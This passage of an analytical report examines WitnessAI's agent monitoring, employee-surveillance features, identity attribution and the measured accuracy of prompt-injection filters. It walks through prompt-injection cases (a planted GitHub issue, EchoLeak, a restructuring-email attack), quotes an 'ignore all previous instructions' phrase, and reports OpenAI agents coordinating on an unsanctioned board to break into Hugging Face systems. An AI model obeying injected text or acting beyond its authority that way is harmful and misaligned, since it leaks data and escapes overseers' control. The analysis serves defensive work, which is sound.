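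These statements don't strictly contradict one another, since a feature that customers can request is available in a sense. But WitnessAI most likely announced Agentic Security in January while it was still an early release for a few customers, and made it generally available some months later. A few hundred sessions is very little for a company that says it protects hundreds of thousands of employees and applications, as one busy software team could produce that many in a week. The funding announcement therefore coincided with the start of the agent product, so the revenue growth WitnessAI reported that day must have come almost entirely from its older tools for monitoring employees and chatbots.

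WitnessAI now sells agent monitoring separately, under the name "Agentic Visibility". Amazon's online marketplace for business software lists a minimum purchase of 1,000 users for the main platform and 2,500 agents for Agentic Visibility, so the products are evidently not intended for small companies.

### Other ways to watch agents

Companies can also watch agents from the device, from inside the browser or through the AI vendor's records. Each method captures something the proxy misses.

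| Method | What it can see | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network inspection | Prompts, responses and tool calls that pass through the proxy | Work inside a vendor's systems; models that run on the device | Certificates, routing, and faults in applications that don't expect inspection |
| Software on the device | Programs, files and local tools, depending on the product | Agents in the cloud; devices the company doesn't manage | Installation and upkeep on every machine |
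| Browser extension | What employees type and read in web-based AI tools | Desktop applications, code editors and agents outside the browser | Installation in every browser |
| Vendor's own logs | The vendor's agents at work, as far as the vendor records it | Other vendors' products; often employees' personal accounts | A separate system for each vendor, and reliance on what it chooses to record |

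Software on the device is the main rival to WitnessAI's approach. Harmonic Security's *AI Has Gone Beyond the Browser, So Has Harmonic* promotes a program that covers desktop applications, coding agents and scripts that contact AI services directly. Harmonic built its business on a browser extension and now says that browser coverage alone isn't enough. Harmonic has a product to sell, but its claim is more believable because it admits a weakness in its older product. Device software can in principle catch the malicious local server that reads a password file, because it can detect the server opening the file.

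The methods overlap in practice. Velatir, another vendor, sells a desktop program that decrypts AI traffic on the laptop, which still requires a trusted certificate but doesn't depend on a gateway. WitnessAI has also moved toward on-device software by putting Stunnel on remote laptops, and the AWS listing includes optional connections to device-security products "to extend coverage".

Vendors' own records are the most promising source for finding agents inside business software, since only the vendor can see everything that happens there. Vendors are also improving these records. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a security center and further access controls for Enterprise plan customers, several of them still in beta. A company that uses only Claude might decide these are enough, but one whose employees also use ChatGPT, Copilot and a dozen smaller tools would have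 to combine records from every vendor. WitnessAI's best argument is that its proxy puts much of this traffic in one log.

### Employees' conversations

That log can contain personal material. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and difficult managers, sometimes on a work computer. A proxy that reads AI traffic collects these conversations along with the source code and customer records it is meant to detect. It can also record what employees do in their personal accounts. Since March 2026, WitnessAI has labeled Claude sessions as personal or enterprise.

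WitnessAI has promoted its software as a way to learn about employees as well as to protect data. In a white paper, WitnessAI (2025) described a feature called Organizational Behavior, which analyzes employees' AI use over time and sorts it into categories such as "Workplace Conflict", "Disengagement or Burnout" and "Potentially Departing Employee". Another feature can recognize when someone is updating a résumé. The company presented this as a benefit to staff, saying the purpose was "understanding and supporting your most valuable asset: your people".

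An employee could reasonably see it differently. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cope with exhaustion hasn't agreed to tell their employer, and may have asked a machine to avoid telling a colleague. The guess could also be wrong. A recruiter who edits résumés all day might look like someone about to leave, and a person drafting a training exercise about workplace conflict might seem to be involved in one. If managers act on such a guess, the employee may never learn why someone else got a promotion. Employees who know about the monitoring may also take their questions to a personal phone, where the company can't see what data they share.

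Other software can also monitor employees. Christl, who studies workplace surveillance, has examined security software that ranks employees by risk over time, and Microsoft's Purview, which companies can use to monitor employees' conversations.

The company responds to privacy concerns mostly by pointing to the separate, encrypted copy of the platform that each customer gets, which is meant to keep outsiders away from the data. Customers can control the encryption keys themselves, but this isn't the default. WitnessAI's *Encryption Overview* lists three choices: WitnessAI can hold the key, it can host a customer-supplied key in a secure hardware module, or the customer can host the key in its own account.

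Even in the last case, the customer has to give WitnessAI's account permission to decrypt the data, because the software has to read conversations to classify and display them. Holding the key lets the customer withdraw that permission later, and separate copies make it harder for a breach at one customer to spread to another. These measures protect the customer, but they don't help an employee who worries that the employer will read the conversation, because the employer is the customer.

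One feature addresses that worry, but only for executives. Carahsoft's *WitnessAI Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's page, advertises a "VIP mode" that keeps their communications private. WitnessAI evidently understands that some conversations with AI are too sensitive for colleagues to read. An employer could give everyone similar protection, for instance by showing security staff the text of a conversation only after a serious alert.

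The law on this varies by country. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis for monitoring, to collect no more than it needs and to tell employees what it collects and why. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to employees, the employer must assess it in writing beforehand. Information about health gets extra protection, which could well cover a guess that someone is burned out. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say in whether and how an employer introduces technology that can monitor behavior or performance.

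The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which a company read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages.

American employers have much more freedom to monitor work devices, especially with employees' consent, but some states require notice. New York, for example, makes private employers that monitor electronic communications tell new employees in writing. Employers in New York and the European Union would generally have to tell employees about WitnessAI's software, which *Adopt AI Without Compromising Security* describes as a layer of security "that employees never have to think about".

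## Tying an agent's actions to a person

When an agent cancels the wrong invoice or publishes private code, the company needs to know who set it to work, and WitnessAI says its software can identify that person. Graves writes that the platform connects human and agent identities, and that when one agent calls another, the platform attributes the result to "the human who triggered the original action". In its documentation, WitnessAI promises to match "every agent invocation" to a specific corporate identity. The same audit log records employees' own use of AI.

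If an employee pastes customer records into ChatGPT in the morning and has an agent export more of them in the afternoon, a single log lets an analyst see both events together. But the log is only useful if it links each event to the right person.

### How the name gets lost

In the bug-fixing session, the GitHub server used access the developer had granted. If the instructions planted in issue 214 worked, GitHub's records could look as though the developer had opened the private repositories and published the code by hand.

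The company could instead give the agent a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. GitHub would then record the agent's name, but not who asked it to act. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, warns that borrowed user tokens and shared service accounts both make actions hard to attribute.

Tying an action to a person gets harder when agents call each other. Suppose Maria, a billing manager, asks her assistant, agent A, to cancel a duplicate invoice. Agent A has no access to invoices, so it passes the job to agent B, which the finance department runs on a cloud server. Agent B cancels the wrong invoice, number 5120, in the billing database. The contents of the logs depend on how agent B logged in.

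| Log | If agent B has its own account | If agent B uses Maria's login |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Maria asked for a cancellation; A called B | Maria asked for a cancellation; A called B |
| Agent B | A called; B canceled invoice 5120 | A called with Maria's login; B canceled invoice 5120 |
| Database | Agent B canceled invoice 5120 | Maria canceled invoice 5120 |

In the first case, an investigator has to work backward from the database to agent B's log and then to agent A's. If forty assistants called agent B in the same minute and its log lists each of them as "assistant", the timestamps won't show which call was Maria's. In the second case, the database records the right person but neither agent, so Maria may have to explain a mistake she never saw.

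WitnessAI's proxy can supply some of the missing information. It detects Maria's request leaving her laptop under her user name and the model's instruction for agent A to call agent B. If the finance department has also routed agent B's traffic through the proxy, WitnessAI can detect the cancellation instruction from B's model. It then has to link the two events, and Graves doesn't explain how it does so.

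It might compare the times and wording of the two requests, or look for an identifier that both agents pass along. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents a convention for such identifiers. Each program copies the identifier into the requests it sends, so that logs in different systems can be matched later. This works only if every program copies the identifier correctly, and it doesn't prove who anyone is.

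### A token with two names

A more reliable method puts both the person's name and the agent's into the credential that the agent presents. Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorization server, often part of the company's login system, issues an access token, a piece of text that the program sends with each request.

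*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension to OAuth that lets a program trade one token for another. It distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the person, so the system that receives it can't tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both the program and the person.

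To get a delegated token, agent A sends the authorization server one token that represents Maria and another that represents itself. The server checks both and, if the company's rules allow it, issues a token with an "act" field, short for actor. Agent B can make a similar exchange before it contacts the database. Its token might then contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
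  "aud": "https://billing-db.example.com",
  "exp": 1796468700,
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "scope": "invoices:cancel",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the system it is meant for, and its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" field names Maria, and "scope" limits what the token permits. The outer "act" names the agent making the request, and the inner "act" names the agent that called that agent. Authorization servers normally sign such tokens, so the database can check that nobody has altered the names. The database can then record that agent B canceled the invoice for Maria after a call from agent A, so nobody has to compare three logs.

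The standard, though, lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a token with two names at all. Jones and colleagues also say that earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", so the database is not allowed to refuse agent B's request because it distrusts agent A.

Two drafts try to fill other gaps. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't represent these relationships consistently across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain as it grows, so one company's server might drop a name that another's would have kept.

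Even a perfect token would be misleading in issue 214, because it would correctly identify the developer and the coding assistant but omit the attacker who wrote the instruction. WitnessAI's method has the same limit, since the developer is the human who triggered the original action. Investigators can use the name in the log to decide whom to ask first, but it doesn't prove that this person is to blame.

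### What the standards bodies require and propose

MCP does not require delegated tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Remote servers that use it should follow OAuth 2.1 and must reject any token not issued specifically for them. Local servers take their credentials from the computer's settings, which can mean an access key that the developer added months ago. The rules draw on ten other standards and drafts, but not on RFC 8693. Agents should include their name with each request, but the name is only a self-assigned label.

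An MCP server often has to contact another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received and requires a separate token for the other service. This makes a stolen token less useful, but the person's name can be lost at this step if the second token belongs to a service account.

An optional addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives companies a partial way to tie an agent's actions to an employee. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how a company's login system can control which MCP servers each employee may use. Every grant the system issues identifies the employee, and the company gets a record of it. The feature is never on by default, and support varies between applications.

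The maintainers of MCP acknowledge that this isn't enough. Their new roadmap, published on 22 August 2026, lists agent identity among its five priorities, according to *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026). *From Humans at the Screen* describes authorization today as "built around a person approving access in a browser". That suits a developer at a laptop, but not an agent that keeps working after its user has gone home, or one that hands part of its task to another agent. A proposal to let cloud platforms vouch for the agents they run was still a draft in late August.

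The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to bind an agent's identity to a person's and how to prevent anyone from later denying an action. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to produce a practical guide, which would be voluntary.

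The most detailed proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) want every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire quickly. They call permanent access keys an "antipattern" because a key doesn't show who is using it. Their tokens identify the user in the "sub" field and the agent in the "client_id" field. An IETF working group had adopted the draft by September, but it could still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

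Kasselman and colleagues also list what an audit log must record: the agent, the person or system it acted for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, and an identifier that links related requests. The log must also include any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. WitnessAI's console covers several of these items, including the agent, the user and the tool. It is less likely to show why an authorization server granted a token, because that decision isn't part of the traffic between the agent and its model.

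The draft would also change how approval works. When a coding assistant asks the developer to click "allow", the approval may be recorded only on the laptop. Kasselman and colleagues say such a click is not authorization by itself, and the agent should convert it into a grant from the authorization server. The service receiving the request could then verify that a person had approved the action.

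### Inference from traffic and proof in the credential

WitnessAI infers responsibility from traffic, so a company can start using it before its databases and suppliers support delegated tokens, which may take years. The proxy also records what Maria typed, which tokens do not contain. If she asked for invoice 5102 and agent B canceled 5120, the recorded conversation would show that the mistake was not hers.

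The proxy's evidence gets weaker further along the chain, however. It is good evidence that the first request came from a laptop where Maria was logged in, but the link between that request and agent B's action may be a guess. If agent B's traffic bypasses the proxy, the proxy's record ends at agent A's call. A delegated token, by contrast, reaches the database, which can check the names before it changes anything.

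The two methods can also interfere with each other. Some agents prove their identity with a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. If an inspecting proxy sits in between, the agent proves its identity only to the proxy. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing individual requests in such cases, because the signature stays with the request when the proxy forwards it. But if the proxy changes a signed part of the message, for example to hide a card number, the signature no longer matches.

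WitnessAI's approach works better than signed tokens when people share an account. If five analysts use one login for an AI service, a token for that login names the shared account, and its signature proves that the name is genuine but not which analyst used it. The proxy can still tell the analysts apart by the user names that the gateway adds, unless they also share a computer login or their requests all come from one server.

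A scheduled agent may run without a person triggering it. Suppose agent B checks for duplicate invoices at two o'clock every morning. Maria may have set up the schedule, but she doesn't start each run, and in a year she may have left the company. Kasselman and colleagues allow for agents that act on their own behalf, and their log records a person only when there is one. Goli recommends that every agent have a named owner. WitnessAI could keep its promise to match every action to a person by recording the owner's name. But an owner is answerable for an agent in a different way from someone who has just given it an instruction, so the log should show which of the two the named person is.

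Actions are even harder to trace to a person when an agent serves customers. Graves says WitnessAI can see what an agent does on a customer's behalf, but customers aren't in the company's staff directory and don't use its gateway. The proxy may detect only a server sending thousands of requests to a model. To link those requests to customers, the company's application would have to attach a customer number to each one. A delegated token could identify a customer who has logged in, but neither method can identify an anonymous website visitor.

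### Does the log explain anything?

Graves writes that WitnessAI captures "decision-making context at runtime, including agent state and execution commands", and that this provides "explainability for agent actions". An agent's state is roughly what it has done so far and what information it is holding, and the commands are the actions it orders. Together they could show that agent B looked up two invoices, compared them and canceled 5120, but not why it chose that one. It might have misread a date or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's note.

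The model's inputs are more helpful. An investigator could see in WitnessAI's log that the assistant received the text of issue 214 just before it opened the private repositories. That would be a strong clue, but a long session contains many documents, and a log doesn't show which of them affected the model's choice.

Tying actions to a person gets much harder when many agents are involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goli cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Even a complete record of which agents posted and read each message would not show which messages had persuaded an agent to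 join in.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a proxy can record whatever part of that reasoning the provider passes on. The record can help an investigator, but it may leave out the real reason for an action. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

To get closer to the cause, an investigator could have the company remove the planted text and rerun the bug-fixing session in a safe copy of its systems. The session would need to be run several times because a model's output varies. If the assistant opened the private repositories only when the text was there, the text was very probably the reason. WitnessAI's stored conversations would supply much of the material for this test, but someone would still have to run it.

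## Screening prompts and responses, and how well it works

A record of who asked for what is most useful after something has gone wrong. WitnessAI also sells filters, which it calls guardrails, that can block or change a message before it reaches a model or a person.

### From prompt to response

Suppose Maria, the billing manager in the invoice example, pastes a customer's card number into ChatGPT and asks for help with a letter. WitnessAI first checks whether one of her employer's policies applies. According to WitnessAI's *Policies Overview*, a policy specifies whose prompts it covers, which models the prompts are sent to, and which guardrails to run. One policy might cover the billing department's use of public chatbots, and another might cover the company's own customer-service bot.

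The guardrails then examine the prompt. Risk Analysis checks for topics such as data theft, violence and harmful code, while Behavioral Activity classifies what the person is trying to do. Data Protection checks for sensitive values, and Model Protection checks for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. When a guardrail finds something, the administrator's settings determine whether WitnessAI allows the prompt, warns the user, blocks the prompt or routes it to a different model. In one of WitnessAI's examples, an employee tries to send proprietary code to GitHub Copilot, and the software redirects it to the company's internal engineering model.

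A sample in WitnessAI's *Prompt-Protect API* shows the checks run on a prompt that contains an American Express number. One took 8 milliseconds and replaced the number with a stand-in, `TEMPLATE_CREDIT_CARD_2`. Another took 61 milliseconds and found no prompt injection. The slowest took 595 milliseconds to label the prompt "Process financial payment". These three started within 9 milliseconds of each other, so they ran side by side, and the user would have waited about 0.6 seconds for them. This is one example from August 2025, not a speed test, but it suggests that someone writing a letter would hardly notice the delay, though the delays would add up for an agent that makes fifty calls in a row.

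Replacing a sensitive value with a stand-in is called tokenization. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text a model reads or the access tokens that agents present.) WitnessAI adds a note telling the model to leave the stand-ins unchanged, then restores the real values in the reply. Maria gets a letter with the right card number, which ChatGPT never received.

This works well when the model only has to copy the value, but badly when it has to use the value, for instance to find two swapped digits. In the sample, the prompt contains the same card number twice, once with hyphens and once without, and WitnessAI gives each version its own stand-in, so the model would reasonably treat them as two cards. Attached files also cause problems. According to WitnessAI's *Data Protection GuardRail*, once an administrator turns on attachment inspection, the warn and route actions stop working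 and only blocking remains.

WitnessAI can also check the model's response. *Harmful Response Prevention GuardRail (Beta)* describes a filter for content involving self-harm, harm to others and illegal activity. A separate guardrail checks that a chatbot stays in its assigned role, so that a car dealer's bot stays on the subject of cars. Neither guardrail is designed specifically to detect that a model has started following an attacker's instructions.

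### Intent and keywords

A keyword filter compares text with a list of words and patterns. WitnessAI's *What is AI DLP?* (2026) gives the example of a physician who pastes patients' names and diagnoses into a public chatbot while drafting a letter to an insurer. The text may contain none of the listed words, so the filter can miss it. Filters also often flag text they shouldn't. *Why we built NER-D* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of the same nine digits appearing as an ID number in one sentence, an invoice total in another and a password in a third. A simple pattern matches all three.

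WitnessAI's patent application *User Configurable, Intention Driven Dynamic Guardrail System* (Ali, Spencer and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes how an intent classifier could avoid both mistakes. An administrator writes a rule with a label, a definition in ordinary language and an action. The label might be "updating résumé" and the definition "the user is writing or improving a job application". A language model converts the prompt and every definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores how close the prompt is to each definition. The rule with the highest score applies if its score is above a set threshold.

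The prompt "Can you make my CV sound more senior?" shares no important word with that definition, but the meanings are close, so the rule should match. The model learns the general task of comparing a text with a definition, and the rules are stored in a separate database, so an administrator can add a rule without retraining the model. However, a patent application describes what a company wants to protect, and the product on sale may work differently.

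A lower threshold catches more résumés but also more harmless prompts that resemble them. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the user's intention doesn't show in the text. A chief financial officer and an employee about to join a competitor might ask for the same summary of the same accounts. WitnessAI can partly get around this by combining intent with the user's identity. The analyst firm Intellyx gives the example of a rule that only the legal team may create or change contracts.

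According to WitnessAI's *Behavioral Activity GuardRail*, the software checks the list of behaviors from the top and applies the action for the first match. For example, a company might list "asking for technical support", which triggers a warning, above "sharing source code", which triggers a block. An employee who pastes source code into a support question would then get only the warning, unless another guardrail catches the code.

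WitnessAI has published research on finding sensitive data by its meaning. A language model usually processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "Paris" in "Paris released a new album", it has not yet processed the words that show Paris is a person. In *Just Pass Twice*, Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026) give the model the sentence twice in a row and classify the words in the second copy, when the model has already processed the whole sentence once. Without the repetition, the score of the smaller of their two models fell from 70.9 to 55.7 out of 100.

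That scale is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items that the system finds). The larger model averaged 74.1 on seven public tests, against 66.2 for the best earlier method. On a broader set of 20 tests, the smaller model averaged 55.5. A system with precision and recall both at 55.5% would miss almost half the items, and almost half its flags would be wrong. The tests are hard because the models had no training examples from them, and the method beat its rivals. But the tests involve things like names in texts about music, restaurants and biology, so they are weak evidence of how well it would find a trading strategy in an employee's prompt.

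### Connecting a custom agent

If a company's own agent runs where its traffic bypasses the proxy, engineers can connect it to WitnessAI through two endpoints, web addresses where a program sends text to be checked. WitnessAI described this setup in June 2026.

Agent B, for example, handles invoices. Before it acts on a request, its code sends the text to the first endpoint, which blocks attacks and replaces personal data and passwords with stand-ins. After the model answers, the code sends the answer to the second endpoint for filtering before a user or another tool receives it. The older *API Reference* lists four calls. Two of them, Input and Complete, do roughly these two jobs, though WitnessAI has not said whether they are the same endpoints.

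The engineers have to write the agent so that it acts on the result. WitnessAI's reply includes a field called `block_flow`, and if agent B's code ignores it, the request goes ahead. The reply is also easy to misread. In the American Express sample, the overall result is "pass" even though the risk score is 3, the highest possible, because the administrator had set Data Protection to warn rather than block. The reply also includes the number of guardrails that failed to run, so someone has to decide in advance whether agent B should continue without them.

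Agents create another problem for tokenization. If agent B has to refund a customer, the payment system needs the real card number. Something has to replace the token with that number after the model writes the tool call and before the payment system receives the call. WitnessAI explains how it restores values in replies to people, but its June post doesn't cover restoring them in tool calls.

### The 99.3% figure

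When WitnessAI released Agentic Control in June 2026, its press release also advertised "a 99.3% true positive rate on employee AI guardrails". At that rate, the guardrails would catch 993 of every 1,000 prompts that break a rule. The figure is for employees' use of AI, so it doesn't measure how well the new agent product works.

An earlier WitnessAI datasheet, *Witness Protect* (August 2025), lists the same number for "99.3% true positive guardrails for model protection", meaning the defense of a company's own models against attackers. Spotting an employee who shares customer records is a different task from spotting a jailbreak, and it would be a coincidence if separate tests of the two had given the same result to a tenth of a percent. More likely, WitnessAI has described one measurement in two ways.

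WitnessAI's other claims are no easier to check. In an August 2025 press release, the company reported "over 99% effective identification of prompt injections" and credited two years of synthetic prompt data, meaning attacks it generated itself. *Protect Your AI Agents, Models, and Chatbots*, also from WitnessAI, advertises a 97% "reduction in model manipulation", which becomes a "97% attack prevention rate" in a file on the company's website. Those are different quantities, because a reduction compares the number of successful attacks with and without the filter, and many attacks fail without one.

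WitnessAI published no test set, method or false positive rate with any of these figures, which makes the 99.3% true positive rate hard to interpret. If the test attacks came from the same generator as the training data, they would all closely resemble attacks the filter was trained on, and a new kind of attack could get past it much more often. A filter that catches 139 attacks out of 140 scores 99.3%, but with so few attacks the real rate could easily be as low as 96%. The false positive rate matters because a filter that flagged every prompt would have a true positive rate of 100%.

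WitnessAI provides better evidence for its data-detection product, which is based on the double reading, than for the 99.3% figure, which has no similar published research behind it. The product's datasheet, *NER-D* (2026), calls its numbers "auditable, not marketing" because reviewers accepted the research for a leading conference. That is mostly fair, since anyone can read how Ewais and colleagues ran their tests, including the one test of the 20 in which an older method beat theirs. But the datasheet's own figures are better than the paper's, with 20 wins out of 20, and Graves attributes them to a newer model that extends the published method.

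### Why false alarms matter so much

The most serious gap is the missing false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags. Suppose a company's employees and agents send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A company with 150,000 employees, like WitnessAI's telecom customer, would reach that total after about seven prompts per employee. At a true positive rate of 99.3%, the filter catches about 99 of the attacks. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the 999,900 harmless prompts it wrongly flags.

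| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Even a false positive rate of 1% would leave a security team with about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. If the filter blocked prompts automatically, nobody would have to check the alarms, but it would interrupt 9,999 harmless requests, and some of the people who made them might switch to personal accounts.

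A filter's alarms are right much more often when what it looks for is common. WitnessAI cites research by its competitor Harmonic Security, which found sensitive data in 8.5% of employees' prompts to popular chatbots, or 85,000 in a million. With the same 99.3% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, a filter would raise about 84,400 correct alarms and 9,150 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right. WitnessAI's employee guardrails might therefore work well for data protection even if an equally accurate filter for prompt injection raised too many false alarms for its users to handle.

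Agents make false alarms a bigger problem because they produce so much text to check. If a coding session involves 40 scans and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless sessions will trigger at least one. Running several filters on the same text has a similar effect. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* calculates that five filters in a row, each with 90% accuracy, would block 41% of legitimate traffic, and recommends keeping the combined false positive rate below 2%. Both calculations assume the errors are independent. In practice, filters often wrongly flag the same unusual prompts, so the combined rate is somewhat lower.

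### Attacks the user never types

The discussion so far has covered only attacks in the prompt. In the bug-fixing session, the developer types a harmless request to fix issue 214, and the attack arrives later, in the issue text that the GitHub server returns. A filter that reads only the developer's prompt would miss it.

WitnessAI acknowledges in its June post that such an attack can succeed "with nothing typed into any prompt the user sees". It adds that scanning both inputs and outputs closes the gap left by filters that check only one.

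Whether WitnessAI catches a prompt injection in a tool result depends on what its scans cover. The company describes one scan before the agent acts and another of the model's output. A tool result is neither the user's request nor the model's answer, but it becomes part of the next message to the model, which the proxy receives. The engineers of a custom agent could also send each tool result to the first scan's endpoint, which accepts any text. But WitnessAI's *Model Protection GuardRail* presents injection as something a user does. Its example is a prompt telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and disclose confidential data. According to the same page, the guardrail is meant for a company's internal models and those it offers to the public, and AWS lists it as a separate purchase from the employee product. A company that buys only the employee product may therefore not have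 an injection filter for its coding agents.

Even a filter that reads every tool result has a harder job than one that reads prompts, because legitimate documents are full of instructions. A bug report has steps to reproduce, and a project's installation guide has commands to run. The filter has to work out which instructions the user would want the agent to follow, and it may not be able to tell from the text of issue 214 alone. OpenAI therefore offers a filter that looks at the agent's next action as well. It compares each action with the user's goal, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, so looking up the weather in Tokyo passes if the user asked about it. Opening private repositories to fix a public bug should fail. The check is less useful when the request is vague, such as "deal with my email".

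EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, shows how this can happen in a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and leak information from the documents. The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything, and it got past a Microsoft filter meant to catch such instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

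WitnessAI cites EchoLeak as a reason to buy protection for agents, but doesn't say whether its product would have stopped it. Copilot retrieved the email on Microsoft's servers, so a proxy could at best have spotted something wrong with Copilot's answer.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which tricks people with a plausible story. LLMBase's summary of the post describes an attack disguised as a message about a corporate restructuring, which tried to make an agent send employee data to an outside address. It worked half the time when users asked for research on their emails. A classifier trained on phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" would have little to flag in it, since real companies send similar emails.

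### What tests of similar filters have found

No one has published an independent test of WitnessAI's filters, so the best available evidence comes from tests of similar products. Much of that evidence comes from vendors. GuardionAI, Alice, StackOne and NeuralTrust have each published a comparison in which their own filter came first.

These results still give an idea of the range of performance. GuardionAI's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* gives both rates for four products. The right-hand column below applies those rates to the imaginary million prompts, 100 of which are attacks.

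| Filter | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 163,000 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 3,000 |

The low scores of the three big cloud companies may partly reflect GuardionAI's choice of attacks or the settings it used. But the table shows how much a filter can improve its score in one column by doing worse in the other, so a true positive rate means little by itself. GuardionAI also reports that 88.1% of its filter's alarms were correct, but the other figures imply that well over half of its test items were attacks. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 1,900 of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

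Other vendors build their tests similarly. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, used 400 samples for each task, about half of them harmful. A balanced test is a sensible way to compare filters, but about 200 harmless samples are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A filter that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the difference between 1% and 0.1% determines whether a security team can use the filter.

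Researchers with less commercial interest in the results have also found many false alarms. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested free filters on emails containing indirect injections. A filter called Deepset caught every attack, but only 64% of its alarms were correct, so it raised about 56 false alarms for every 100 attacks. PIGuard did better, with 79% of its alarms correct and, judging by its combined score, about 94% of attacks caught. The test may have overstated how well both filters work, because its harmless examples came from a separate collection of chatbot prompts, which are probably easier to distinguish from malicious emails than harmless emails are.

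Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters built into several AI platforms. The prompt filters often flagged requests to review code by mistake, apparently because harmless code can look like an attack. This is a problem for coding agents, which work mostly with code. Some attacks that used role-play or indirect requests got past the prompt filters, and the response filters did not always catch the harmful output that followed, though they rarely raised false alarms.

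All these tests use fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated all twelve published defenses they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Defenders reply that an imperfect filter is still useful because it makes attackers do more work. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, about one in 200 attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. With a filter that stops 90% of those successful attacks, an attacker would need about 2,000 attempts on average. Posting 2,000 strange issues on GitHub takes effort and gives the company many chances to notice. A filter also deters careless attackers and catches copies of known attacks, which make up a good part of the attacks in circulation.

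This argument is sound for an attacker who has to guess blindly, but weaker for one who can buy the same filter, or find a similar one, and practice in private. Attempts also aren't independent, which the average doesn't show. Once a wording gets past the filter and works on the model, the attacker can reuse it on every company with the same setup until somebody notices.

In December 2025, OpenAI used automated attacks to find weaknesses in the agent built into its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as patching exploits before anyone uses them. OpenAI also updated the agent with a model trained to resist the attacks it had found. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI believes such attacks may never be fully "solved", though it was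 "optimistic" about reducing the risk over time, according to The Decoder.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that prompt injection can be fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that the agency's David C advised defenders to concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks. A company using WitnessAI's software would therefore still need to limit what its agents can access.

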